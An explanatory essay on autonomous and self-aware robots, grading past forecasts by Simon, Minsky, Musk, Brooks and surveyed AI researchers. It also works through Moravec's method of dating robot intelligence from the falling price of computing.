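# Timelines for autonomous robots and the effect of research scale and funding

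## What is an autonomous robot, and what would make one self-aware?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person controlling it during the task. Self-driving taxis and pavement delivery robots are already in use. In the Encyclopædia Britannica article *robotics*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) traced the word "robot" to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and a Czech word for hard, unpleasant work. Since the 1950s scientists and engineers have predicted that autonomous robots would soon take over household and factory labour, and some have predicted machines aware of themselves. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what they meant by "autonomous", "general-purpose" and "self-aware".

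### From a script to autonomy

The international standard for robot terms, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps both definitions. Under them, a remote-controlled arm that can do nothing on its own is a "robotic device", not a robot. In 2003, Moravec similarly excluded the remote-controlled submersibles that service offshore oil platforms, though people often call those robots too.

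Autonomy comes in degrees, which the job of clearing a table after dinner can illustrate. The table has two bowls, two plates and a cup on it, and a drying basket to one side.

A *scripted* robot replays motions that an engineer stored beforehand. It can pick up a bowl that is exactly where it was during programming, but if the bowl has moved ten centimetres, the gripper misses it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, leaves out the large majority of industrial robots because they follow scripts or a human operator. A script can include some sensing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford textbook, gives the example of a welding robot that constantly uses feedback to correct its motion. The textbook still classes this as automation, because engineers have arranged the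 factory around the robot and worked out in advance what might vary.

Under *teleoperation*, a person at a distance controls the robot's motion in real time. The bowl can then stand anywhere, because the operator sees it through the robot's cameras. Onlookers can easily miss that there is an operator. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away* reports that Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus handed out snack packets at a conference in Austin in November 2026 while a human controlled it remotely. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on the home robot NEO, describes an early press trial in which a person in a virtual-reality headset steered every movement. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A trial like that is decent evidence about hands, motors and balance, but it doesn't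 show whether software could do the operator's part.

A robot can be partly autonomous. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a study of remote driving over rough ground, places direct control, safeguarded control, shared control and supervised autonomy along a continuum. In safeguarded control, the operator steers but cannot override certain safety limits. At the dinner table, a person might guide the robot's arm while software stops it before it reaches the window.

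In *supervised* operation, the robot clears the table and a person stands by to take over when something goes wrong. Some robots already do paid work this way. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that makes control software for robots, reported that a warehouse robot packed customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with a remote team to step in when it had trouble. If that figure is a share of working time, as it is for a laundry-folding robot in the same report, an eight-hour shift would contain about 17 minutes of human control. This matters for forecasting, even if it may not matter to the warehouse, because every such robot still needs part of a person's time.

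An *autonomous* robot does the whole job on its own. In their textbook, Gammelli and colleagues describe a loop of seeing, thinking and acting. In a robot that picks up bowls, for example, software finds the rims in the camera images, chooses a bowl and a grip, and plans a path. Motors follow the path under feedback control, and the next image shows whether the gripper is holding the bowl. The parts of the loop can run at different speeds. In the textbook's drone example, the route planner runs about 10 times a second and the flight controller about 200 times. Many newer systems combine these stages in a single neural network that turns images into motions.

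*Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) includes a test much like the imagined table. Two robot arms had to move two bowls into a drying basket, passing each bowl from the right gripper to the left. The bowls started at random spots inside a marked region, while the plates, the cup and the basket stayed put. A trial succeeded only if both bowls ended up stacked in the basket. Sometimes the right gripper missed the blue bowl's rim, and sometimes the left gripper took too shallow a hold and the bowl fell when the right one let go.

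Autonomy does not measure skill, though. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats the autonomy of software agents as a design decision that need not depend on their capability, and the same applies to robots. A robot that relies on remote operators becomes fully autonomous if they are removed, but it then makes more mistakes, such as breaking dishes.

### General purpose is a further demand

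Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, from books to bags of sweets. It works at close to human speed, and Rivière and Denain put its task in their highest category, production deployment. It cannot clear a table or do anything else outside its station.

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks, including in places that nobody set up for it. It needs both range and what roboticists call transfer, which is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data. A robot system can have plenty of one and little of the other. *TAO-DA* (2026) describes a system with wide range in a single restaurant, where six robots shared more than 20 service tasks and the whole system succeeded in about 92% of 101 full trials. The company Figure mainly tested transfer, giving its humanoid only three chores but in 30 homes it had never entered.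 The robot completed the whole chore in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

New tasks are harder still. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a model that the company calls general-purpose, meaning it can control many kinds of robot in many kinds of task. The company had collected no demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. When asked to do this, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better with step-by-step verbal coaching. Rivière and Denain regard transfer as the main bottleneck, and advise against assuming it unless a demonstration explicitly shows it.

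### Why clearing a table is hard

People clear tables without thinking, which is probably one reason they have so often misjudged how hard it is to build a robot that can do the same. From the start, computers could easily do long calculations that people find hard, but they struggled to recognise a cup or cross a cluttered room. This mismatch is called Moravec's paradox, and Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation for it in *Rise of the Robots*, a 2008 Scientific American article. Our ancestors had to recognise things and find their way to get food, escape predators and protect their young, and hundreds of millions of years of evolution specialised the brain for these tasks. Their survival didn't depend on long division, so people are slower and more awkward at arithmetic than a cheap computer, because they do it with a brain that evolved for something else.

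The explanation does account for one mistaken forecast. According to Moravec, experts in the 1950s saw how well computers calculated and expected robots to be cleaning floors within a decade or two. It is less useful for predicting dates, because some of the old evolved abilities have been harder to automate than others. In 2008 Moravec still listed both recognition and navigation as things people did far better than computers. By February 2026 Rivière and Denain found navigation in commercial use, with robots delivering food in several cities, while most handling and assembly remained in the laboratory. Touch may explain part of the difference, since human hands have thousands of touch receptors for judging grip and pressure (Euronews, 2025).

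### What people mean by "self-aware"

The term covers at least three different things.

One form of self-awareness is having a *self-model*, an internal representation of the robot's own body or state that it uses to predict the results of its actions. With a self-model, a robot can compute before it moves that the far plate is out of reach, or that its left gripper has become weaker since yesterday. A simple version is standard in industrial arms, whose software calculates the hand's position from the angles of the joints. More interestingly, some experimental robots have learned the model from their own movements.

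Another is the ability to *report and reason about oneself*. For example, a robot asked why a bowl broke might answer that its left gripper had not closed when the right one let go. This counts only if the answer depends on what happened in the grippers, since a language model trained on enough human apologies could produce the same sentence with no access to them. One could test this by secretly weakening a different part of the robot, asking again, and checking whether the answer changes in the right way.

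A robot has *conscious experience* if dropping the bowl feels like something to it. We can't tell whether it does from an accurate self-model or a truthful report about a gripper.

These meanings are easily confused. In Robohub's *Self-awareness, robot rights, and today's robots* (2012), the robotics researcher AJung Moon recalled a seminar at which a student presented work on "self-awareness" for home-care robots. The term referred to a set of variables in a program. Moon compared this with the dictionary's "awareness of one's own personality or individuality" and worried about how the public would interpret it. Moon had once programmed a robot to move in a way that people read as hesitation, but was careful not to conclude that the robot could hesitate. The same article mentions the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection. No robot had passed it by then.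 Passing would be evidence about a robot's model of itself but little evidence that it has experiences, since an engineer who knows the test can write a program to pass it.

A robot could be fully autonomous without having any conscious experience. Autonomy, as defined above, requires a robot to sense, decide and act without a person at the controls. An observer can check each of these without deciding whether the robot feels anything. For example, a robot that cleared every table in a large restaurant for a year without help would be autonomous even if it had no feelings.

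A machine able to cope with everything in a real home might need such a rich internal organisation that it would also have experience. Moravec argued in Scientific American that computers will eventually match human perception and thought, because brains obey physical laws that a computer can simulate, though he conceded that the issue was controversial. If autonomous robots did turn out to have experience, that would be a discovery about them, not part of the definition of "autonomous". Every forecast about autonomous robots could therefore come true without settling whether any robot is conscious.

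### What a forecast has to state

On 18 November 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that Optimus would be able to do the dishes and take out the trash in "about 12 to 18 months" (Mancini, *Elon Musk Says ‘Pretty Much Everyone’s Going to Want One’*). This is fairly good for a robot forecast because it specifies both a task and a date. Musk described doing the dishes as picking up a plate with food still on it, wiping, washing and drying it, and putting it away safely. His timeline puts this between November 2027 and May 2028.

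It would still be hard to score. Suppose that in May 2028 Tesla releases a video of one Optimus washing one plate, in Tesla's own kitchen, on the ninth attempt. Was Musk right? The quoted words don't settle it. They leave out the conditions (whose kitchen, which plates, whether a remote operator may help), the reliability and the probability. Here is a version that one could score, with numbers invented for illustration:

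There is a 30% probability that by 18 May 2028 an Optimus with no remote operator will wash and put away the dishes from a family dinner, in homes it has never entered, without breaking anything in at least 90 of 100 trials.

Rivière and Denain write similar task descriptions, which become forecasts when given a date and a probability. Their furniture test requires a robot to assemble an IKEA dressing table it has not trained on, taking at most four times as long as an average person. The assembled table must be sound enough for normal use.

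A reliability figure needs to specify what it covers, such as one object, one whole task or a month of work. A robot that handles each object correctly 95% of the time will clear a table of ten objects without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), if errors are independent. Customers may also judge reliability over months. Moravec found that industrial buyers of mobile robots rejected machines that worked flawlessly for one month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over someone's foot, but would forgive a fault after six good months.

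Without a stated probability, nobody can tell a bold guess from a confident prediction. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 30% forecast above would score 0.09 if Optimus failed and 0.49 if it succeeded, while a forecast of certain success (*p* = 1) would score 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. A single score means little, but the average over many forecasts helps show whose confidence deserves attention.

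A forecast also needs to specify which event it dates. In November 2025, Sunday Robotics released a video of its robot Memo clearing a dinner table and loading the dishwasher, Euronews reported. If a demonstration under the maker's control is enough, the forecast that "a robot will clear a table" has come true. The release of a first product is a different event, and a company can meet a date for it by selling a robot that does little. Musk said in 2022 that people could probably buy an Optimus "within three to five years", according to Fortune (2022). 1X takes orders at $20,000 for NEO, which will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can book remote experts for harder jobs.

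Widespread use may come decades after the first sale, or never. In 2003 Moravec called the Mailmobile, which carried office post along a track sprayed on the floor, the most successful service robot to date. About 3,000 had been sold since the late 1970s. Rivière and Denain use five categories, from early research to production deployment, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses four time scales. A timeline needs at least to distinguish the laboratory demonstration, the first product and widespread use.

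### Where money comes in

Some forecasts also assume a certain level of effort. Moravec wrote in 2003 that robots would probably reach human-level intelligence within fifty years if progress kept its pace and gave rise to a large industry. Others have made the date depend on a national effort the size of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. These forecasts are hard to score, because if nobody spends the money, a missed date does not show that the forecast was wrong. Judging them requires separate evidence about how much sooner robots arrive when spending rises.

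## How accurate have past forecasts of autonomous robots been?

Forecasts that machines would soon do all human work have missed by decades, and the best-known promises about self-driving cars missed by years. Forecasts about single tasks have a more mixed record. In 2016 machine-learning researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and to outrun the fastest people by about 2028. The laundry forecast was too optimistic, but a robot outran the fastest people earlier than expected.

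### Simon and Minsky

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man could do. This is unusually clear for a forecast of its kind, because it covers both plumbing and accountancy and sets a deadline of 1985. Simon was predicting what machines would be capable of, so slow adoption by employers would not excuse a missed deadline. Rivière and Denain's survey found that, forty-one years after the deadline, robots still do most handling and assembly only in laboratories.

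The other famous forecast is harder to attribute. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight".

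The forecast was wrong, since nobody had such a machine in 1978, but it is poor evidence about Minsky's judgement because he later said that Darrach had misquoted him. Darrach also wrote that other researchers found the timetable optimistic and tended to ask for 15 years. If so, they were wrong too. Language models can now discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but greasing a car, the one item on the list that plainly needs hands, is still hard for robots.

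### The self-driving promises

Driving should have been easier to forecast, because a car has few controls and roads have markings and rules. In September 2012, when California legalised tests of self-driving cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said people could "count on one hand the number of years until ordinary people can experience this". In August 2016 Ford announced plans to put a car without a steering wheel into ride-hailing services in 2021. Two months later Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 Musk promised that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis the following year.

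Ford never launched its car, and in 2022 it closed the company developing the software. Tesla met neither of Musk's dates. In July 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that all of Tesla's driverless taxis still had a human driver on board or following in a chase car.

Brin's forecast came closer. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving company, began giving rides to selected families around Phoenix, with an employee behind the wheel ready to take over. This could generously be counted as some ordinary people experiencing self-driving cars on time. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, and by 2025 it was operating in five major cities. Its early rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped running in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a person whom another vehicle had just hit.

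Even Waymo's cars rely on people. Brooks counts three groups: customer-service agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who go out to shut a door that a passenger left open. The remote staff usually go unnoticed, but their role became visible on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes Waymo's explanation that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood waiting, traffic jammed and Waymo suspended the service. By the definitions used earlier, a Waymo is supervised on any trip where it needs advice and autonomous on the rest.

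### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050, when he will be 95. Many of them answered optimistic claims that others were making at the time. He labels them in three ways:

- NET ("no earlier than") means that the event will not happen before the given year.
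- BY means that it will happen by the given year.
- NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050.

In his January 2026 review, Brooks concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened but still rely on people the companies do not mention. In July he decided to drop the long tables from future reviews and gave early verdicts on seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028. That left 19 undecided, none dated before 2030.

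The table sets some of his robot predictions beside the older forecasts. The verdicts in the last column are not always his.

| Made | Forecast | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Simon: machines capable of any work a man can do | 1985 | Wrong |
| 1970 | Minsky, as quoted in *Life* (he disputed it): a machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Wrong |
| 2012 | Brin: ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Right only if a safety driver is allowed; otherwise about three years late |
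| 2016 | Ford: cars with no steering wheel in ride-hailing services | 2021 | Wrong |
| 2016 | Musk: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Wrong |
| 2019 | Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Wrong |
| 2018 | Brooks: first driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | NET 2021 | Wrong by under three months if the Phoenix suburbs count |
| 2018 | Brooks: driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Almost certainly right; Waymo's target for 2026 was ten cities |
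| 2018 | Brooks: driverless taxis in a major US city that stop anywhere in their area | NET 2032 | Probably wrong if remote help is allowed; otherwise open |
| 2018 | Brooks: a robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory NET 2026, product NET 2030 | First date looks right; second open |
| 2018 | Brooks: a robot that helps elderly people physically in several ways | NET 2028 | Very probably right |
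| 2018 | Brooks: a robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door, in regular use | NET 2028 | Very probably right |
| 2018 | Brooks: dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |

This is a much better record than Musk's, but partly because of the format. A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is right whether the event comes late or never comes. Someone who had written "NET 2100" beside every item in 2018 would have made almost no mistakes so far. For instance, Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. Brooks counts the prediction as correct and, in the same passage, calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". He also thinks robots that can help elderly people are much further away than 2028, because nobody funded the basic research he had expected.

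BY predictions are riskier, and he made few of them about robots. In his full list, the four robotics entries in the table have eight dates, seven of them NET. The exception is dexterous hands by 2040, after which he wrote "(I hope!)". Of the seven predictions he decided early in July 2026, six were NET, and he scored all six as correct. The seventh said that private companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. They are not, and he admits he was too optimistic.

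Still, a "no earlier than" (NET) prediction can be useful when others promise an earlier date. Anyone who believed Brooks's 2018 prediction about driverless taxis in 50 cities would have had good reason to doubt Musk's 2019 promise of a million robotaxis.

Brooks also judges his own predictions, and sometimes has to decide what their wording means. In 2018 he meant taxis with no human help at all. In July 2026 he relaxed this for the 50-city prediction and counted services like Waymo's, which use remote help. That made the prediction easier to fail, but he reasonably still expects it to hold, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to fifty in a single year. Another prediction says that no major US city will have driverless taxis with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" before 2032, even in a restricted area. Yet in January Brooks himself described today's robotaxis as services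 that feel like Uber or Lyft. If remote help is allowed, Waymo already seems to offer what he ruled out until 2032, except that riders may have to walk a short distance to the car. If it isn't, the prediction still holds, but no company is really selling the service it describes.

A smaller problem is that Brooks judged some predictions 18 months early because he had seen no visible progress in eight years. His reasoning is convincing for helping elderly people out of bed, because he knows of no robot that can do even one such task repeatedly. It is slightly less convincing for parcel delivery, although he points out that today's food-delivery robots need someone to load them, a customer to unload them and a remote operator on standby. Demonstrations can improve a great deal in 18 months, as the Beijing races described below did in 12, so I would wait until 2028 before adding these two predictions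 to the total.

News from late 2026 gives little reason to doubt the predictions that remain open. Brooks wrote in July that nobody had shown a robot coping with the clutter and steps of real homes, and that much of what companies film is "humanoid theater" on sets with wide walkways. Figure's trial in unfamiliar homes is harder to dismiss as theatre, but its robot finished the chore only a little over half the time, far short of coping with almost any home. Scott Walter, a robotics analyst at the investment fund RoboStrategy, said after robot games in August 2026 that a dexterous and robust hand was "still elusive", according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026). Brooks expects dexterity to stay poor beyond 2036. He has long experience with robots, having co-founded a company that put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, but he also has a warehouse-robot business that would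 not obviously benefit from a humanoid boom.

### What AI researchers expected

A survey avoids some of these problems, because respondents answer fixed questions and do not grade themselves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied. The questions covered 32 tasks, including three that needed a robot body. Each person saw only a few tasks, so each robot task received forecasts from between 28 and 35 people. Most specialized in machine learning rather than robotics.

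Some respondents named the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to each person's three answers, giving the probability that person *i* assigned to success by year *t*. They then averaged the curves:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

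The median date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents and about 250 estimates for each task. That round added a robot task, wiring a house given the information an electrician would get. The 2022 dates below come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's 2023 essay on how accurate the experts' forecasts had been.

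| Task for a robot | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | About 2022 | 2027 | Within ten years |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised hardware | Late 2024 | 2027 | Within ten years |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | Early 2028 | 2032 | Within ten years |
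| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | Not asked | Not asked | 2040 |

The first two dates were too early. When Alexander graded the list in 2023, the 2016 date had passed and no robot had matched shop staff at folding laundry. Physical Intelligence has reported that robots now fold laundry for paying customers, but this is easier than folding it as fast as a shop assistant. Assembling any LEGO set requires great dexterity, and robot assembly was still mostly laboratory work in early 2026, more than a year after the experts' date.

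The forecasts are hard to judge strictly, though, because the two later surveys defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. A wealthy laboratory might be able to build a LEGO robot but choose to work on something else.

The forecast for robot runners erred in the opposite direction. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). Most could hardly move without an operator, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), and the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. At that point, 2032 must have looked like a reasonable date for a robot to beat the best human runners.

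A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor ran the half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, navigating by itself. The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but it was remote-controlled and lost under rules that rewarded autonomy, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026). About 40% of the robots ran autonomously.

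The autonomous winner averaged about 2 minutes and 23 seconds per kilometre, or just under 12 minutes for every 5 km. The human record for 5 km is about twelve and a half minutes. Nobody staged the exact race described in the survey, and teams could pick their robots up when they fell. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that the winner needed lifting after a collision, but this was near the finish, long after the first 5 km. It seems fair to count the milestone as met, about two years before the date in the 2016 survey and six before the date in the 2022 survey.

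Robots also got faster on the track in August, when the best robot time for 1,500 metres fell to 2:21, from 6:34 in 2025. The human record is 3:26. However, the sprinters' builders had removed wrists, hands and several joints to save weight, Walter told Live Science, and the robots could accelerate in a straight line but couldn't stop without crashing. In the 4 × 100 metres relay, where robots have to pass a baton, only one team completed the race and reached the final. It won in 4 minutes and 11 seconds, Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) reports, while the best human teams take about 37 seconds.

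The experts underestimated how quickly engineers could make a specialised running robot and overestimated how quickly robots would learn to use their hands. Only three robot tasks are old enough to check, far too few to establish a general bias. On the full list of 32 tasks, which is more informative, Alexander counts six forecasts by the 2016 respondents that were too early and six that were too late.

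That balance may have been partly luck. AI did nine tasks earlier than experts had predicted in the 2022 survey and none later, even though respondents were answering nearly the same questions with six more years of evidence. AI had already done some of the nine when the survey went out. ChatGPT did five others about three months afterwards, when respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. The order in which experts expected AI to do the tasks also had almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which it did them. Alexander suspects that whenever someone asks for a forecast, people give a length of time that sounds right for a hard problem, such as six years. The forecasts for laundry and the race seem to fit this pattern, since both dates became four or five years later in the six years between 2016 and 2022.

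There is other evidence that many respondents had no settled date in mind. In the 2023 survey, people who named a year for a 50% chance that machines could do every task chose one 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the report). Published medians combine the two formats, so they show neither this gap nor the disagreement among respondents. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the raw answers on when machines could replace a shop salesperson. For 2043, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 30% to 90%. A date of 2040 for wiring a house should probably be read as "not soon", give or take a decade or more.

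### Do past failures count against present forecasts?

They count for something, but less than people often suppose.

One reason is selective memory. People still quote Simon and *Life* because their forecasts were so badly wrong, but we can't learn how often forecasts fail from a collection of famous failures. We need a list made before anyone knew the results, including the dull forecasts that came true. Brooks's list and the surveys come closest, and neither shows consistent failure. Selection affects sceptics too. Brooks almost predicted in 2018 that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew too little about the subject. This was sensible, but it means his score covers only the questions he chose to answer.

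A second objection is that methods have changed, but the self-driving promises of 2016 and 2019 came after that change. When Simon was writing, programmers wrote a machine's rules by hand, whereas most new robot software learns from data. If hand-written rules were what held robots back, the failures of the 1960s are weak evidence about the 2030s. By the time of the self-driving promises, however, neural networks had already transformed image recognition, and the companies had cars that could drive impressive demonstration routes. The extra years were spent on unusual situations, such as a city with no working traffic lights. Learning from data did not remove that problem, and homes have plenty of unusual situations too.

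In other fields, AI has advanced faster than some sceptics expected. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, was about 2050. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is for school pupils, and a gold medal doesn't mean first place, but the result suggests that 2050 was much too late.

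The milestones that arrived decades early should make anyone less confident that household robots won't do the same. But a mathematician can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one proof that works, and a computer can check it, whereas a robot that fails at washing dishes breaks plates. Running was a good target for rapid progress partly because it has a single number to improve and a crash after the finish line doesn't matter. Paid work in homes is more like driving a taxi, where rare failures determine whether the service can operate.

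For driverless taxis, missed forecasts have been better evidence of delay than of impossibility. Brin forecast five years, but the taxis took eight to reach the suburbs of one city and about thirteen to reach five major cities. Anyone who concluded from the missed dates in 2018 that driverless taxis would never come would also have been wrong.

A forecaster's record also matters. Musk currently forecasts that Optimus will do the dishes within 12 to 18 months, but he was wrong about the coast-to-coast drive and overestimated the number of robotaxis by about a million. His date therefore deserves less trust than the same date from a forecaster who had usually been right, though his record doesn't settle whether the robot can be built.

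## Can the date be worked out from the price of computing?

Musk, Brooks and the surveyed researchers all gave dates based on judgement, but Hans Moravec tried to calculate one. He assumed that a robot would need about as much computing power as a brain, estimated how much that was, and extrapolated the falling price of computing to the year when that much would be affordable. Cheap computers reached his estimate roughly on schedule, but robots have developed more slowly than he predicted, including simple ones that he expected to run on far weaker computers.

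### From the retina to the whole brain

In the 1970s Moravec worked at Stanford on a cart that steered by camera. It moved a metre at a time, standing still for 10 to 15 minutes before each move while a computer processed the view, according to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of his career. The computer ran about a million instructions a second, or 1 MIPS. Moravec concluded that no program could make such a slow computer see as people do.

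To find out how much faster it had to be, he looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose work a program could copy, and chose the retina. His calculation in Scientific American has four steps:

1. Circuits in the retina look for edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. An efficient robot-vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ operations a second.
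3. The brain weighs 1,500 grams and those circuits weigh 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000.
4. Matching the brain therefore takes 75,000 × 10⁹ operations a second, or about 10¹⁴ in round numbers.

Most of the risk is in the third step, which assumes that every gram of brain computes as much as a gram of retina. Moravec called this a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, After All* (2003). In the mid-1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. This estimate was lower because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so a gram of brain contains fewer of them.

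His first figure, from 1974, was lower still, at 10¹². He reached it by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), an essay he wrote at Stanford, gives a version of this calculation for 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change a thousand times a second. It concludes that together they have about a million times the power of the laboratory's computer.

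### How much time money buys

A transistor cost about $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970, so the price was falling a hundredfold every decade. Extending that trend gives the price of a computer as powerful as the brain in any future year. Predicting a date also requires an assumption about how much someone will pay for one, and Moravec repeatedly had to lower his, as he described in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

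| Forecast made | Operations a second | Money assumed | Date expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | An effort on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | An effort like that of the weapons laboratories, for one supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 for an ordinary computer, with no special programme | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 for a personal computer | About 2030 |

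The value of a bigger budget follows from the price curve. Suppose a machine costs *C* today and its price falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*r*ᵗ, so a buyer with a budget *b* can afford it when

*t* = log(*C*/*b*) / log *r*

Multiplying the budget by *B* brings that date forward by

log *B* / log *r* years.

If the price of computing falls a hundredfold each decade, log₁₀ *r* is 0.2. Spending ten times as much therefore brings the date forward by 1/0.2 = 5 years, and spending a hundred times as much brings it forward by 10. The first five years cost an extra nine times the original budget, and the next five cost another ninety times.

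The formula comes close to reproducing Moravec's own dates. The largest scientific computers of the late 1970s sold for around $10 million, according to his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978). Getting the same computing power for $10,000, a thousandth of that price, would take another 15 years. His estimate of the brain's computing power had also risen tenfold by the mid-1980s, which adds five more years. Adding these 20 years to 2000 gives 2020, the early end of his new range.

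It also shows why the brain estimate need not be very accurate. If the estimate of 10¹³ is too low by a factor of ten, the date is only five years later.

The faster computing prices fall, the less time extra money saves, because the same computing power soon becomes affordable without it. Moravec found that the computing power available for a given price doubled every two years before 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. At those rates, a budget ten times larger makes a given amount of computing power affordable about 6.6, 5.0 and 3.3 years sooner, respectively.

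More funding can produce one machine early, but a useful robot has to be cheaper than the person it replaces. In 2003 Moravec compared a supercomputer, at $500 an hour or more, with a human driver at perhaps $10. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper each decade, that fiftyfold gap takes about eight and a half years to close. An Apollo-scale programme might have produced a thinking machine in 1984, but a computer costing billions would have been too expensive to use for jobs like cleaning floors.

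No such programme began. AI's promise had faded by the 1970s, and its laboratories still used computers of about 1 MIPS while the weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers. Moravec suspected that AI researchers were partly to blame. In the 1978 version of his essay, he wrote that they avoided saying their computers were too weak for fear that the field would look impractical and lose funding.

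### The computers came, mostly on time

Moravec's most hopeful forecast failed badly. In the 1976 essay he expected the mass market for microprocessors to cut prices a thousandfold in ten years, so that $1 million would buy the power of a human brain by about 1986. By his later account, a 1-MIPS workstation still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. Matching a brain would have taken a million of them, at a cost of tens of billions. Bare processors would have cost less than whole workstations, but not by the factor of ten thousand or more needed to bring the total down to $1 million.

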